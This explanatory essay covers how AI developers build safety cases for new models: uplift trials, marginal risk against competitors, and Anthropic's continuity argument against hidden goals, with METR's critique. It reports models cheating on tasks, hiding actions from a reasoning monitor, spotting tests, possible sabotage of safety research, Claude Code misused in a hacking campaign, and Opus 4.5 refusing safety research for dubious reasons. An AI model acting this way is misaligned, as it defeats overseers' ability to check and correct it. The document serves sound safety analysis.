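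A non-inferiority test, which uses a margin like the δ described earlier, avoids this. With a margin of one percentage point, the new version in this example would fail until the developer collected better evidence. Lee and colleagues use such a test in another of their patterns, for systems with no known right answers, and it would suit the update pattern better.

The update pattern has no separate step for finding new capabilities. Lee and colleagues have a different pattern for that, called discovery-driven evaluation. The developer looks for unexpected hazards, explains what causes them, adds safeguards, and then shows with statistical confidence that the remaining risk is below a threshold. They suggest using both patterns for the same chatbot, one for updates and the other for newly discovered capabilities. The combination resembles a difference-only assessment, except that neither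 pattern requires the developer to check how a new capability affects the old results.

Companies that build products on another developer's model may not know there is a change to assess, because the developer may update the model without telling them. Lee and colleagues recommend that every safety case state which changes require a new evaluation, but a company can apply such a rule only to changes it can detect.

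### Known and novel cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) divides risk by how well people understand it. The template is for an inability argument about cyberattacks. It separates conventional attacks, which resemble those that security specialists already know, from new forms of AI-enabled attack, which it calls novel.

For conventional attacks, the developer describes an attacker, a method and a target. For example, the attacker might be someone with some technical knowledge but no security expertise who looks for flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer then tests whether the AI system can raise that person's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer starts with the scenarios that require the least skill, assuming that a system that cannot help with these is unlikely to be dangerous in the others.

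Developers may be unable to describe novel attacks in advance, so the template leaves these largely to monitoring after release. The developer watches how people use the system and how attacks are changing elsewhere. It also needs a procedure for revising the safety case when it learns of a new risk, and an emergency plan for taking the system offline.

"Novel" here means new to the world, as it does in OpenAI's "Critical" level. If human attackers already know how to carry out an attack, the developer would test for it before release, even if the predecessor could not support it. The template leaves only unprecedented attacks to monitoring, so it is stricter about new capabilities than it may first appear.

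Goemans and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in this plan. A novel attack could do damage before the developer notices and responds, and the developer would have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw the product. If anyone can download and copy the model, withdrawal may not be possible. They do not work out solutions, but think a complete safety case should include them.

They wrote in 2024 that earlier language models had not led to novel cyberattacks, and that threats from autonomous systems were still speculative. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The AI did most of the work, and people stepped in for a few important decisions. Anthropic noticed the campaign in September and spent about ten days investigating it, banning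 accounts and alerting victims.

Monitoring stopped this campaign only after some of the break-ins had succeeded, which is the first weakness that Goemans and colleagues describe. They treat their two categories, attacks that resemble known ones and attacks that do not, as complete by definition, but this campaign is hard to place in either. The attackers relied mainly on ordinary hacking tools, so most individual steps were conventional, while the degree of automation was new. If an attack resembles known ones in its parts but not as a whole, a developer who tests only the parts may unintentionally leave the combination to monitoring.

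By 2026, developers no longer had a good reason to rely on monitoring for autonomous attacks, because a developer can describe such an attack and test for it before release, as AISI did with its simulated company network. If the model succeeds, the developer has to argue that safeguards make the model safe, rather than that the model is incapable of the attack.

Monitoring is still necessary for attacks that nobody has imagined, but some of it can happen before wide release. OpenAI discovered how its long-running model got around restrictions while the model was in limited internal use and OpenAI could still pause access. A developer could give a new model to a small group first and set a condition for wider release, such as a certain number of hours of monitored work without a serious new type of failure. This would put fewer people at risk while the developer learns how the model fails,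 although a small group is unlikely to try everything that attackers will.

### Whether a general ability can be isolated

The battery was a physical part, and scientists can purify a new protein, but a developer cannot separate an AI model's ability to plan from the rest of the model and test it alone. The developer can observe planning only while the model is doing something, and almost every task with many steps involves some planning.

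A narrow scientific skill is easier to assess. Suppose a new model can predict how changing an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, will affect the enzyme's behaviour. The developer can test the model on enzymes whose behaviour laboratories have already measured and count how often it is right. The developer can then ask specialists which risk scenarios depend on such predictions. The skill might help someone make a dangerous substance, but it has little to do with whether the model deletes a customer's files or gives bad financial advice, so the comparison with the predecessor remains reasonable for most scenarios.

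The harm from such a skill also depends on conditions outside the model. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, discuss a model that could help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. They point out that the model cannot produce this harm alone, because someone must also have hostile intentions and the resources to use the information. A developer can examine which of these conditions are hardest for an attacker to meet. Habli and colleagues favour a safety case for the whole system in which people use the model, with separate but connected arguments about the model and its setting.

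Better long-term planning affects nearly every scenario. A model that plans better may be better at fraud, hacking and hiding its mistakes, and at useful work that leads people to give it more permissions. In the worked example used earlier, the successor's two old scenarios caused 6 units of harm a year and the new one caused 3, for a total of 9 against the predecessor's 10. Suppose the developer had measured the old scenarios only in short tasks, and each causes twice as much harm when the model works for days. The old scenarios then cause 12 units, which brings the total to 15, more than the predecessor's 10. Even if the developer assessed the new scenario perfectly, it underestimated the harm from the old ones by 6 units, twice the harm from the new one.

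The developer could try to isolate planning by changing the model's setting. For instance, it could run the new model on the same tasks with and without a one-hour limit. Since the model is the same in both runs, a difference in harm would show what the extra time allows. Running the predecessor without a limit would be less helpful if it stopped after an hour anyway. The developer could also release the new model with the one-hour limit and a human check, which would keep the conditions close to those in which the predecessor was safe. But changing the setting isolates an affordance rather than the capability, and a model that plans better may behave differently even within the hour, for example by preparing work that it or another copy could continue later.

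How the developer made the new model matters too. FAO/WHO recommended that scientists compare a modified plant with a nearly identical parent grown under the same conditions. If a developer makes a new model by giving its predecessor a little extra training on enzymes, the predecessor is something like such a parent, so differences in behaviour probably come from the extra training. If the developer instead trains a new model from scratch with more data and computing power, many things change at once. Even if the developer advertises only better planning, it has no good reason to assume that everything else stayed the same.

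Assessing only what has changed saves a lot of work when a new capability affects two of 40 scenarios, but almost none when it affects all 40. In the second case, the developer can still reuse the predecessor's test designs and its list of known failures, but must run longer versions of the tests and reconsider every safeguard that relied on tasks being short.

A narrow skill can also have broader uses if a model gains it together with a general one. A model that only predicts how enzymes behave needs a person to decide what to do with each prediction. A model that can also work unsupervised for a week might choose an enzyme, order laboratory tests, study the results and try again, if it has access to a service that runs the tests. Testing its predictions one at a time would not show how well it could do this.

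## Comparing with people and existing tools instead of the predecessor

Comparing a new model only with a predecessor that could not do a task at all may overstate how much harm the new model's release adds, because specialists, search engines or another company's model may already make the same harm possible. Some researchers and developers therefore use a different comparator. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including human performance on specific tasks, the state of the world at an earlier date and a competitor's model. The choice of comparator can change whether a model looks safe or dangerous.

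For a scientific skill, the obvious comparison is with people working without the model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety research should measure harmful uplift in people directly, because it currently emphasises fixed benchmarks, outside annotators and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour from the model.

### An uplift trial in a biology laboratory

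Most public uplift studies in biology have tested written planning or the ability to find information. The largest to test practical laboratory work is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. All received safety training and a four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the usual classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests, so the trial measured how much they could help without that safeguard.

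The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

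The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

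The interval is this wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%.

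The intermediate results gave more evidence of uplift. In the cell task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group's successes came about six days sooner. The model group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial because completion rates were so low, and an unplanned analysis is weaker evidence than a planned one.

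A developer could use the estimate to argue that these models gave beginners modest help at most, but the harm also depends on how many people try. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt something dangerous and 1% succeed. Multiplying the success rate by 1.4 would raise the number of successes from 10 to 14. If access to a model also doubled the number of people who tried, there would be 28. The trial could not measure whether access leads more people to try, because its participants had already agreed to take part and were paid for their time.

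The participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would. Four in ten of those with access never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used the models more did no better in the cell task, and the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, or applying them to models connected to tools that automate laboratory work. AI developers have released much more capable models since then.

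### Abilities that no control group has

An uplift trial works best when some people can already do the task without help. If nobody in the control group succeeds, researchers can't divide the model group's success rate by the control group's, because the control group's rate is zero. They can still subtract, but the difference is just the model group's success rate.

Small trials are a poor way to detect even this. If four of Hong and colleagues' 77 model users had succeeded and nobody in the internet group had, the same test would have given a P value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Five successes against none would have given 0.03.

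A truly new ability would also be hard to score. Hong and colleagues knew the right answer, so they could compare each participant's DNA with a reference sequence. If a model proposes something no scientist has thought of, evaluators have no reference and may need many experiments to find out whether it works. They could instead test the model on scientists' unpublished findings, but that would only show whether the model can match current science, not how far it can go beyond it.

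The comparison also depends on which people are chosen. Hong and colleagues point out that a beginner may be unable to recognise a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. A specialist can do both, so a model that barely helps beginners might still help a specialist do something no specialist has done before. But a control group of specialists would score zero on that task, just as the predecessor did. People can therefore replace the predecessor as a baseline only if some of them can already do the task without the model.

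Anthropic's 2026 assessments reflect this difference. The system card for Mythos Preview lists two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biology scenario, as well as expert red-teaming and automated tests. Anthropic concluded that the risk of the model contributing to known kinds of chemical or biological weapon was very low but not negligible. It judged the risk for novel weapons low, but with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) had already called novel weapons an "inherently uncertain threat model".

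### An agent and a person in the same job

When the new capability is autonomous operation, the natural comparison is with a person doing the same job. A company that would otherwise give a week of software maintenance to an employee or contractor can ask whether the AI agent would do more harm than that person.

In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose a general version of this test. They argue that before an organisation replaces an existing process with an AI system, it should compare the two to make sure the change brings an improvement without added risk. The comparison of human and mixed pairs of reviewers described earlier is a small example. Chen and colleagues focus on cases where nobody has the correct answers needed to score either side, perhaps because outcomes take years to appear or cost too much to check. They note that people often consider long-standing processes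 safe by convention. An employer may therefore have no figure for how often its own staff cause serious harm.

There appears to be no published comparison of how much serious harm AI agents and employees do in the same job. Even a good comparison of one agent with one person could mislead, because agents differ from employees in how many can work at once, how fast they act and how similar their mistakes are.

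Suppose an employee makes one serious mistake in 2,000 hours, or about a year of work, and an agent makes one in 4,000 hours. The agent is twice as safe per hour. But a company that runs 1,000 copies of it day and night will have about 2,190 serious mistakes a year. It would take 4,380 employees to work the same number of hours, and they would make about 4,380 mistakes. If the company would have hired only 500 people without the agent, they would have made about 500 mistakes, so the agents more than quadruple the total. As with the per-task reading, whether the model reduces the number of mistakes depends on how much work would have been done without it.

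An agent's speed affects how much damage it does before anyone can intervene. If it takes half an hour for someone to respond to an alarm, a person deleting the wrong customer records at ten a minute will delete 300 in that time, while an agent deleting 1,000 a minute will delete 30,000. Employees can also do damage quickly if they run a faulty program, so the comparison should include the software that people normally use in the job.

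Agents that make the same mistake at the same time are a problem even if they make no more mistakes than people on average. If 100 employees each have an independent 1% chance of making a certain mistake on a given day, the company can expect one such mistake a day, and the chance of more than ten on the same day is below one in 100 million. If 100 copies of an agent share a flaw that has a 1% chance of appearing on a given day, and it affects every copy when it appears, the average is still one mistake a day, but the company can expect 100 at once on about three or four days a year. If the company can repair ten mistakes at once but not 100, the agents are far more dangerous than the employees they replaced.

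This also weakens the common safeguard of having one worker check another's work. If two people each miss 5% of faults independently, only 0.25% get past both. Two copies of the same model may miss the same faults, in which case up to 5% get past both.

Anthropic compares AI models with employees mainly as a warning. It considers serious sabotage very unlikely if models cannot reliably do complex technical work and people are heavily involved in reviewing their work. But if models routinely did important technical work with very little oversight, as senior technical employees do, Anthropic thinks catastrophic sabotage would be "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and how closely people monitored them.

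One of Anthropic's scenarios shows why a single employee is a poor comparison. A model that helps with safety research deliberately works badly, for instance by writing faulty code or pursuing unpromising ideas. An employee who did this occasionally would have little effect on the company, but a model that did it everywhere could make the research much less effective, even though each act would look like an ordinary mistake. Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was unlikely to do this often. It also estimated that such behaviour would probably not make any particular experiment or safeguard take more than four times as long, because people were still frequently involved in all the critical work.

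It is better to compare the model with the whole workforce that would otherwise have done the job, with its usual tools and supervision, than with one employee. The company could then compare the worst day of each as well as the average day. But it would need good records of its employees' mistakes, and those records would probably not include rare disasters.

### Competitors' models as the baseline

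A capability that is new to one developer may already exist in a competitor's model. The developer can then treat the scenario as matched, using the competitor's model in place of the predecessor, and report only the marginal risk. The first developer to reach a capability has no comparable model to use, as when Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's 32-step network.

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published frameworks for managing severe AI risks. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI found that at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to marginal risk relative to competitors, explicitly or by implication. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if another company released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously, acknowledge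 the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor and conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

There is a reasonable case for such rules. If an attacker can easily get the same help from another model, blocking the request achieves little, and the effort might prevent more harm elsewhere. The difference in risk is also easier to estimate than the total risk, as it is in a comparison with a predecessor. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, adds that a standard fixed at, say, 2023 levels could hold back careful developers while others went ahead with weaker safeguards. Such a standard would also ignore changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI.

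The argument depends on attackers being able to switch freely between models. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know that a riskier model exists, or may find it harder to use than a popular one. Attackers might also combine two models with different strengths to do something neither model could help them do alone. Before relaxing its own safeguards, a developer would therefore have to measure the capabilities of the competitor's model, check that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and predict how attackers would respond. Companies often keep details of their models' capabilities and safeguards secret, and they already find it hard to assess their own models.

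Accidents are different because nobody chooses the most dangerous model in order to have one. If a second company's model starts to give harmful medical advice, its users face a new danger even though the first company's users already faced it. If accidents are independent, and the other developers together have a chance q of causing a catastrophe, a new developer with a chance p raises the total chance by p(1 − q). With p at 1% and four competitors at 1% each, the new developer adds 0.96 percentage points, so the risk from competitors is almost no excuse for the risk it adds.

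Competitors greatly reduce a developer's marginal risk only if they are already very dangerous. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that, because there are only three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one of them should naively be only three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter disagreed and imagined three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. Any two of them together have a 96% chance of causing one, so the third raises the total by only 3.2 points, to 99.2%, and its marginal risk is about 31 times lower than the total. In the same discussion, one reader doubted that anyone justifies building advanced AI on the grounds that the marginal risk is small, and said developers build it because they believe their own involvement improves the odds of a good future. That may be their motive, but the published frameworks do use marginal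 risk to decide which safeguards are necessary.

Meta's framework has a similar problem. It counts a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Once two companies have models that can each support the scenario, neither model is strictly necessary, so on a literal reading neither is critical. Williams and colleagues compare marginal arguments of this kind to the case of a worker who develops cancer after exposure to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine's operator could say that its failure to protect the worker made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five operators liable.

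A model's marginal risk also depends on the date of the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Suppose a type of attack caused 10 units of harm a year in 2023 and causes 14 now that several models can assist it. If a new model would raise this to 15, it would add 1 unit on the post-AI baseline, but AI as a whole would have added 5 since 2023. If every developer compares its model only with the latest ones, total risk can rise substantially even though each release adds little. The paper's review of developers' policies found that they did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

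### Anthropic's two estimates

To deal with this, Anthropic set out to assess two levels of risk for each type of catastrophe in its February report: how much its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and how much risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like its own. The second assessment prevents a company from excusing a dangerous model merely because others are just as dangerous.

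In the earlier example of five developers with a 1% chance each, the first figure is 0.96 percentage points and the second is 4.9%. The gap can be much larger for misuse. If attackers could get identical help from five models, removing any one of them might change almost nothing, so each developer's first figure would be close to zero. The second figure would still include all the harm attackers could do with such models.

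The second figure, however, describes a hypothetical industry, and the actual risk could be higher if other companies have weaker safeguards than Anthropic. The assessments are also mostly in words rather than numbers. The report's summary gives one overall verdict for each threat, such as "very low but not negligible", which leaves outsiders little to check. Someone still has to set a limit on acceptable risk before either assessment can be turned into a decision.

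*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) gives comparison a more limited role. It recommends comparing a model with "appropriate base cases" to distinguish minimal from substantial increases in risk, but also setting limits for intolerable risk, with a margin of safety because the estimates are uncertain. A small increase could then be unacceptable if it took total risk over the limit.

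This is closer to ordinary risk management, in which an organisation decides what level of risk is acceptable before it evaluates a particular risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that emerging AI safety practices often fit poorly with such established methods and may undermine them. A baseline that moves whenever a competitor releases a model is hard to reconcile with criteria set in advance. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that the choice of baseline is unresolved. It suggests that developers could commit to safety standards at least as strict as those now common in the industry, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to make the comparison. Sharing this information would make claims about competitors easier to verify, but current standards may not cover a capability that no model has had before.

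## Using an older model's record as evidence about a more capable one

A predecessor that lacked an ability cannot serve as a baseline for harm from that ability, but its record may still be useful evidence of the new model's propensities. This is the continuity argument, which Anthropic has relied on in its risk reports since 2025.

Anthropic uses the argument to address the danger that a model has what the company calls coherent misaligned goals. A model with such goals would consistently pursue something its developers did not intend, across many situations, and would try to stop them finding out. The argument runs as follows:

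1. If an earlier model had had such goals, people would probably have noticed, because they used it heavily and it was bad at hiding things.
2. Nobody noticed any sign of them.
3. Anthropic built the new model in a similar way.
4. The new model therefore probably has no such goals either.

An older model's record may be poor evidence about a more capable one if the older model had misaligned goals without showing them, or if the new model differs from it in a way that matters.

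### How Anthropic's version changed

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is a trial assessment of whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage important work. In the full assessment, Anthropic (2025) compared Opus 4 with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Customers had used Sonnet 3.7 very widely, and Anthropic's staff had used it to write code on the company's research systems. Researchers inside and outside Anthropic had also spent at least several person-years looking for worrying goals in it, and had seen no viable attempt at sabotage.

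The record of earlier models partly reassured Anthropic about Opus 4 in four ways. Sonnet 3.7 had been poor at subtle deception even when testers tried to provoke it, so Opus 4 was unlikely to be good enough at it to get past all of the company's safeguards. Earlier models had behaved in use much as they had in tests, so the tests of Opus 4 were probably a fair guide too. Sonnet 3.7 did not seem to hide reasoning steps in text that people could not interpret, and Opus 4 reasoned in a similar way. Finally, Anthropic used Sonnet 3.7 to run and score some of the tests of Opus 4, and Sonnet 3.7's good record made secret sabotage of those tests less likely.

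The pilot report also gave something close to a rule for when its argument would stop applying to new models. It assumed gradual progress, and said this assumption would break if, for example, the next model went through at least five times as much reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), or if its initial training brought gains equivalent to five times the computing power. Anthropic found that the report's conditions covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

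By February 2026, Anthropic was comparing a new model, Opus 4.6, with an earlier one, Opus 4.5. It kept three of the four points and dealt with hidden reasoning separately. It also acknowledged that nobody could use this kind of argument to show that all of its future models would be safe. The argument required wide experience with a similarly trained model that was not dramatically less capable, and an active search for warning signs that had found nothing significant. Even then, someone could change a new model's goals by tampering with its training data, and the record of earlier models would not reveal this.

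These conditions were harder to meet for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gave the continuity argument "less overall weight" because capability increased more from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than between previous releases. Anthropic still counted the argument as some evidence because it saw enough continuity in the parts of development that matter most for a model's goals.

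Anthropic also became more cautious about related experiments in which its researchers had deliberately trained models to misbehave. They had found that small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce consistent or subtle misalignment. In February, Anthropic treated this as some evidence about Opus 4.6, although the experiments had mainly used models no more capable than Claude Sonnet 4. In April, it conceded that Mythos Preview was so much more capable than those models that the findings might well not apply to it.

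Anthropic did not quantify "less overall weight", so readers can't tell how much weaker the argument had become. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) also clarified that some of its remarks about future risks concerned only failures similar to those it had found in Mythos Preview.

The argument was easier to make for Claude Opus 5 in July. Anthropic (2026) had already rated the risk from misalignment as very low for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two configurations of one model. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which avoided the problem that had weakened the argument in April, and it showed no new worrying tendencies, so Anthropic gave it the same rating. Any mistake in Fable 5's rating would carry over to Opus 5.

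In August, Anthropic assessed a more capable model that it called Model 2 and planned to use only internally. According to the forum post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, Anthropic still assumed that its earlier models behaved similarly because it had trained them in similar ways, and used this to help show that severe, widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have gone undetected. But it raised its overall rating for this type of risk to "low". According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, the individual claims supported a rating of "very low", but the company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

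Part of the difficulty was measuring capability. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as less confident in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. Without tests that register such increases, a developer cannot easily check that the older model is "not dramatically less capable", as the February argument requires.

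The remaining measures also gave conflicting results. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's combined capability index, which he equates with about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A developer could therefore call the two models close or far apart, depending on which of these measures it used.

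### Putting figures on the argument

Some invented figures show how much the conclusion depends on each premise. Suppose that, before looking at any record, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the earlier model has hidden goals, and a 90% chance that heavy use would have revealed them if it did. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have hidden goals, and heavy use would reveal them in 90. Of the 910 models with clean records, 10 (1.1%) would have hidden goals.

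If p is the initial probability that a model has hidden goals and s is the chance that its record would have revealed them, the probability of hidden goals after a clean record is p(1 − s)/[p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]. This assumes that a model without hidden goals never causes a false alarm.

The 1.1% is for the earlier model, and it applies to the new one only if the two are alike in the relevant respects. If the developer thinks there is a 50% chance of this, and otherwise returns to the initial 10%, the figure for the new model is half of 1.1% plus half of 10%, or about 5.5%. Further experience with the earlier model would hardly lower this figure, because it would still be 5% even if the developer were certain that the earlier model was harmless.

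Now suppose hidden goals would have shown only 20% of the time. Of the 100 models with such goals, 80 would go unnoticed, making up 8.2% of the 980 models with clean records. The table combines the two doubts.

| Chance that hidden goals would have shown | Record certainly applies to the new model | 50% chance that it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 8.2% | 9.1% |

In the last case, a long and spotless record has lowered the developer's estimate by less than one percentage point.

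The estimated probability that the new model has hidden goals could even end up above the developer's initial 10%. If greater capability makes hidden goals more likely, the developer should use a higher figure than 10% for the case where the old record doesn't apply. If that figure is 20%, with a 90% chance of detection and a 50% chance that the record applies, the overall estimate is about 10.5%.

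Even a long line of earlier models provides limited evidence about a newer one. Anthropic's February report lists 17 entries for models released before Opus 4.6. If all 17 were free of hidden goals and were independent results of the same training process, a developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the process produces models with hidden goals less than about 16% of the time. But the models are not independent, and the oldest were much less capable than the newest, so the evidence is probably even weaker.

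### Whether the earlier model would have tried

The chance that hidden goals would have shown depends on whether the model would have acted on them and whether someone would have noticed. In its April argument, Anthropic emphasises that its earlier models were bad at concealment, which makes detection more likely. But a model that is bad at concealment, or too weak to achieve much, also has less to gain by acting. If it would have acted only 20% of the time, the figure is 8.2% even if people would have caught every attempt.

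Anthropic is more confident that it has ruled out misalignment that appears across a broad range of situations than misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Mowshowitz points out that the context might be one where the model is confident that nobody is testing it, or where it has enough leverage to gain a lot. An older model with fewer abilities and permissions may rarely have been in either situation, so its good behaviour elsewhere is weak evidence about a successor that often will be.

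Anthropic accepts that a model could decide it cannot risk getting caught and behave well for many months after release. But it argues that a model would struggle to develop this strategy in secret, and thinks it very unlikely that one no more capable than Opus 4.6 would have done so without earlier, clumsier failures that revealed the problem. It also draws some reassurance from limited studies of recent models' internal workings.

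This is a good reply to the concern that a model is scheming, because the model would have to plan its deception while people could read much of its reasoning. It works less well against a tendency that has never had an occasion to appear. For example, an accountant who would steal only if left in sole charge of the money will look honest until then without having to plan any deception.

The reply also assumes that development passes through a stage at which a model is inclined to deceive but still does it badly. If the steps between models are small, developers have a reasonable chance of seeing that stage, but a jump as large as the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview could skip it.

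Even so, a record of real use leaves less doubt than test results about whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests. But when prompted, all the models it tested could reliably tell its test scenarios from real use, so it could not rule out that they had behaved differently because they recognised a test. If earlier models had behaved well only for their testers, their behaviour should have changed after release, and Anthropic reports no major change of this kind that mattered for safety.

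Anthropic mentions one near-exception. Opus 4.5 sometimes refused, for dubious reasons, to take part in certain kinds of AI safety research. Anthropic's tests missed this, but AISI found it before the public release. The company considers the refusals rare and easy to get around.

The forum post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that developers may be good at removing faults that are easy to detect, but that their success so far does little to rule out much harder problems in future models. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz similarly argues that a misaligned model could pass every test with a fairly simple strategy, if it settled on one during training without anyone noticing. He was confident that Mythos Preview's alignment was as Anthropic described it, but he worried about what the same reasoning would miss in a more capable model.

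### METR's review

Anthropic's February *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 used the continuity argument to compare the model with Opus 4.5. METR reviewed the report, had access to text that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and could ask the company questions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, but disagrees about how continuous the model is with Opus 4.5. After learning how the two models' training and scale differed, METR concluded that the changes were too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to provide strong assurance about Opus 4.6. METR's own measurements of the models' abilities, which it called very uncertain, also supported this conclusion.

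METR wanted Anthropic to support its claim with evidence, such as experiments in which similar changes in training and scale had little effect on a model's behaviour. METR classed this as a minor issue because it was unlikely to alter the overall conclusion. Anthropic revised its report in March, and METR dropped eight other objections but not this one.

The disagreement is a problem for the argument because Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were supposed to be an easy case. Outsiders cannot settle it because Anthropic keeps some details of how its models differ confidential. When Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, METR reworded one point to reveal less about the changes in scale and training. The people who must rely on the claim that two models are similar can therefore do little to check it.

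METR's results also give some reason to doubt that a newer model will have its predecessor's tendencies to the same degree. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found that Opus 4.5 had cheated in five attempts and Opus 4.6 in 19. On a separate set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of attempts, probably more than twice as often as Opus 4.5. METR warns that neither comparison is rigorous, partly because it ran the models on different infrastructure and looked for cheating in different ways. Cheating on a task is also very different from having hidden goals, but if one bad tendency can roughly double between adjacent versions, others might change too.

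A similar change occurred with the next model. In February, Anthropic knew of no case in which Opus 4.6 had apparently tried to hide its actions from a monitor that could read its reasoning. By April, it had seen the rare attempts at concealment by early versions of Mythos Preview described earlier, though it did not regard these as evidence of a consistent hidden goal.

METR points out that Anthropic never said, even roughly, how much or what kind of misbehaviour would suggest such a goal. This makes it hard to test the claim that earlier models showed no warning signs, because Anthropic can decide after each incident whether it was a warning sign.

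METR (2026) adds that it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This evidence is about the new model itself, so it does not depend on whether the two models are alike. A developer does not have such evidence when deciding whether to release a model, but can collect some through a staged release of the kind described earlier.

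### Ariane 5

Engineers face the same problem when they reuse a component in conditions its record doesn't cover. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. An inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the failure to software reused from Ariane 4, a smaller rocket on which it had worked.

The software was part of the system that measured the rocket's position and movement. One of its calculations produced a number related to horizontal velocity, which the computer converted into a format that could hold no value above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number always stayed below that limit. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number became too large. The conversion failed, and the unit running the software shut down. The backup unit had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier because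 it ran identical software.

The engineers had anticipated such errors. They had identified seven numbers that might cause one, and had protected four. They left the other three unprotected to save computing capacity, reasoning that those numbers were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true on Ariane 4, but nobody had checked it thoroughly against Ariane 5's flight path, and the unit's specification did not include data about that path.

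The software's good record was genuine, and it could probably have guided Ariane 4 safely for years more. The version on Ariane 5 was as similar to the old one as it could be, but this did not make Ariane 5 safer, because the new rocket inherited the flaw too. In the same way, two AI models trained alike may share a harmful tendency that appears only when a model has certain abilities or permissions. If only the newer model has them, the earlier model's clean record would be accurate and the third premise of the continuity argument would be true, but the conclusion would be false.

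Anthropic uses earlier Claude models to test later ones. An earlier model with a good record as a judge may still share a blind spot with the new model, just as an identical backup can share a fault with the system it backs up.

Ariane 5's engineers had an easier task than AI developers in one respect, because they knew the path the rocket would take and which numbers might overflow. The inquiry found that they could have exposed the fault on the ground by simulating that path. An AI developer can test a model in longer sessions or with more permissions, but has no comparable list of the quantities that must stay within the old range.

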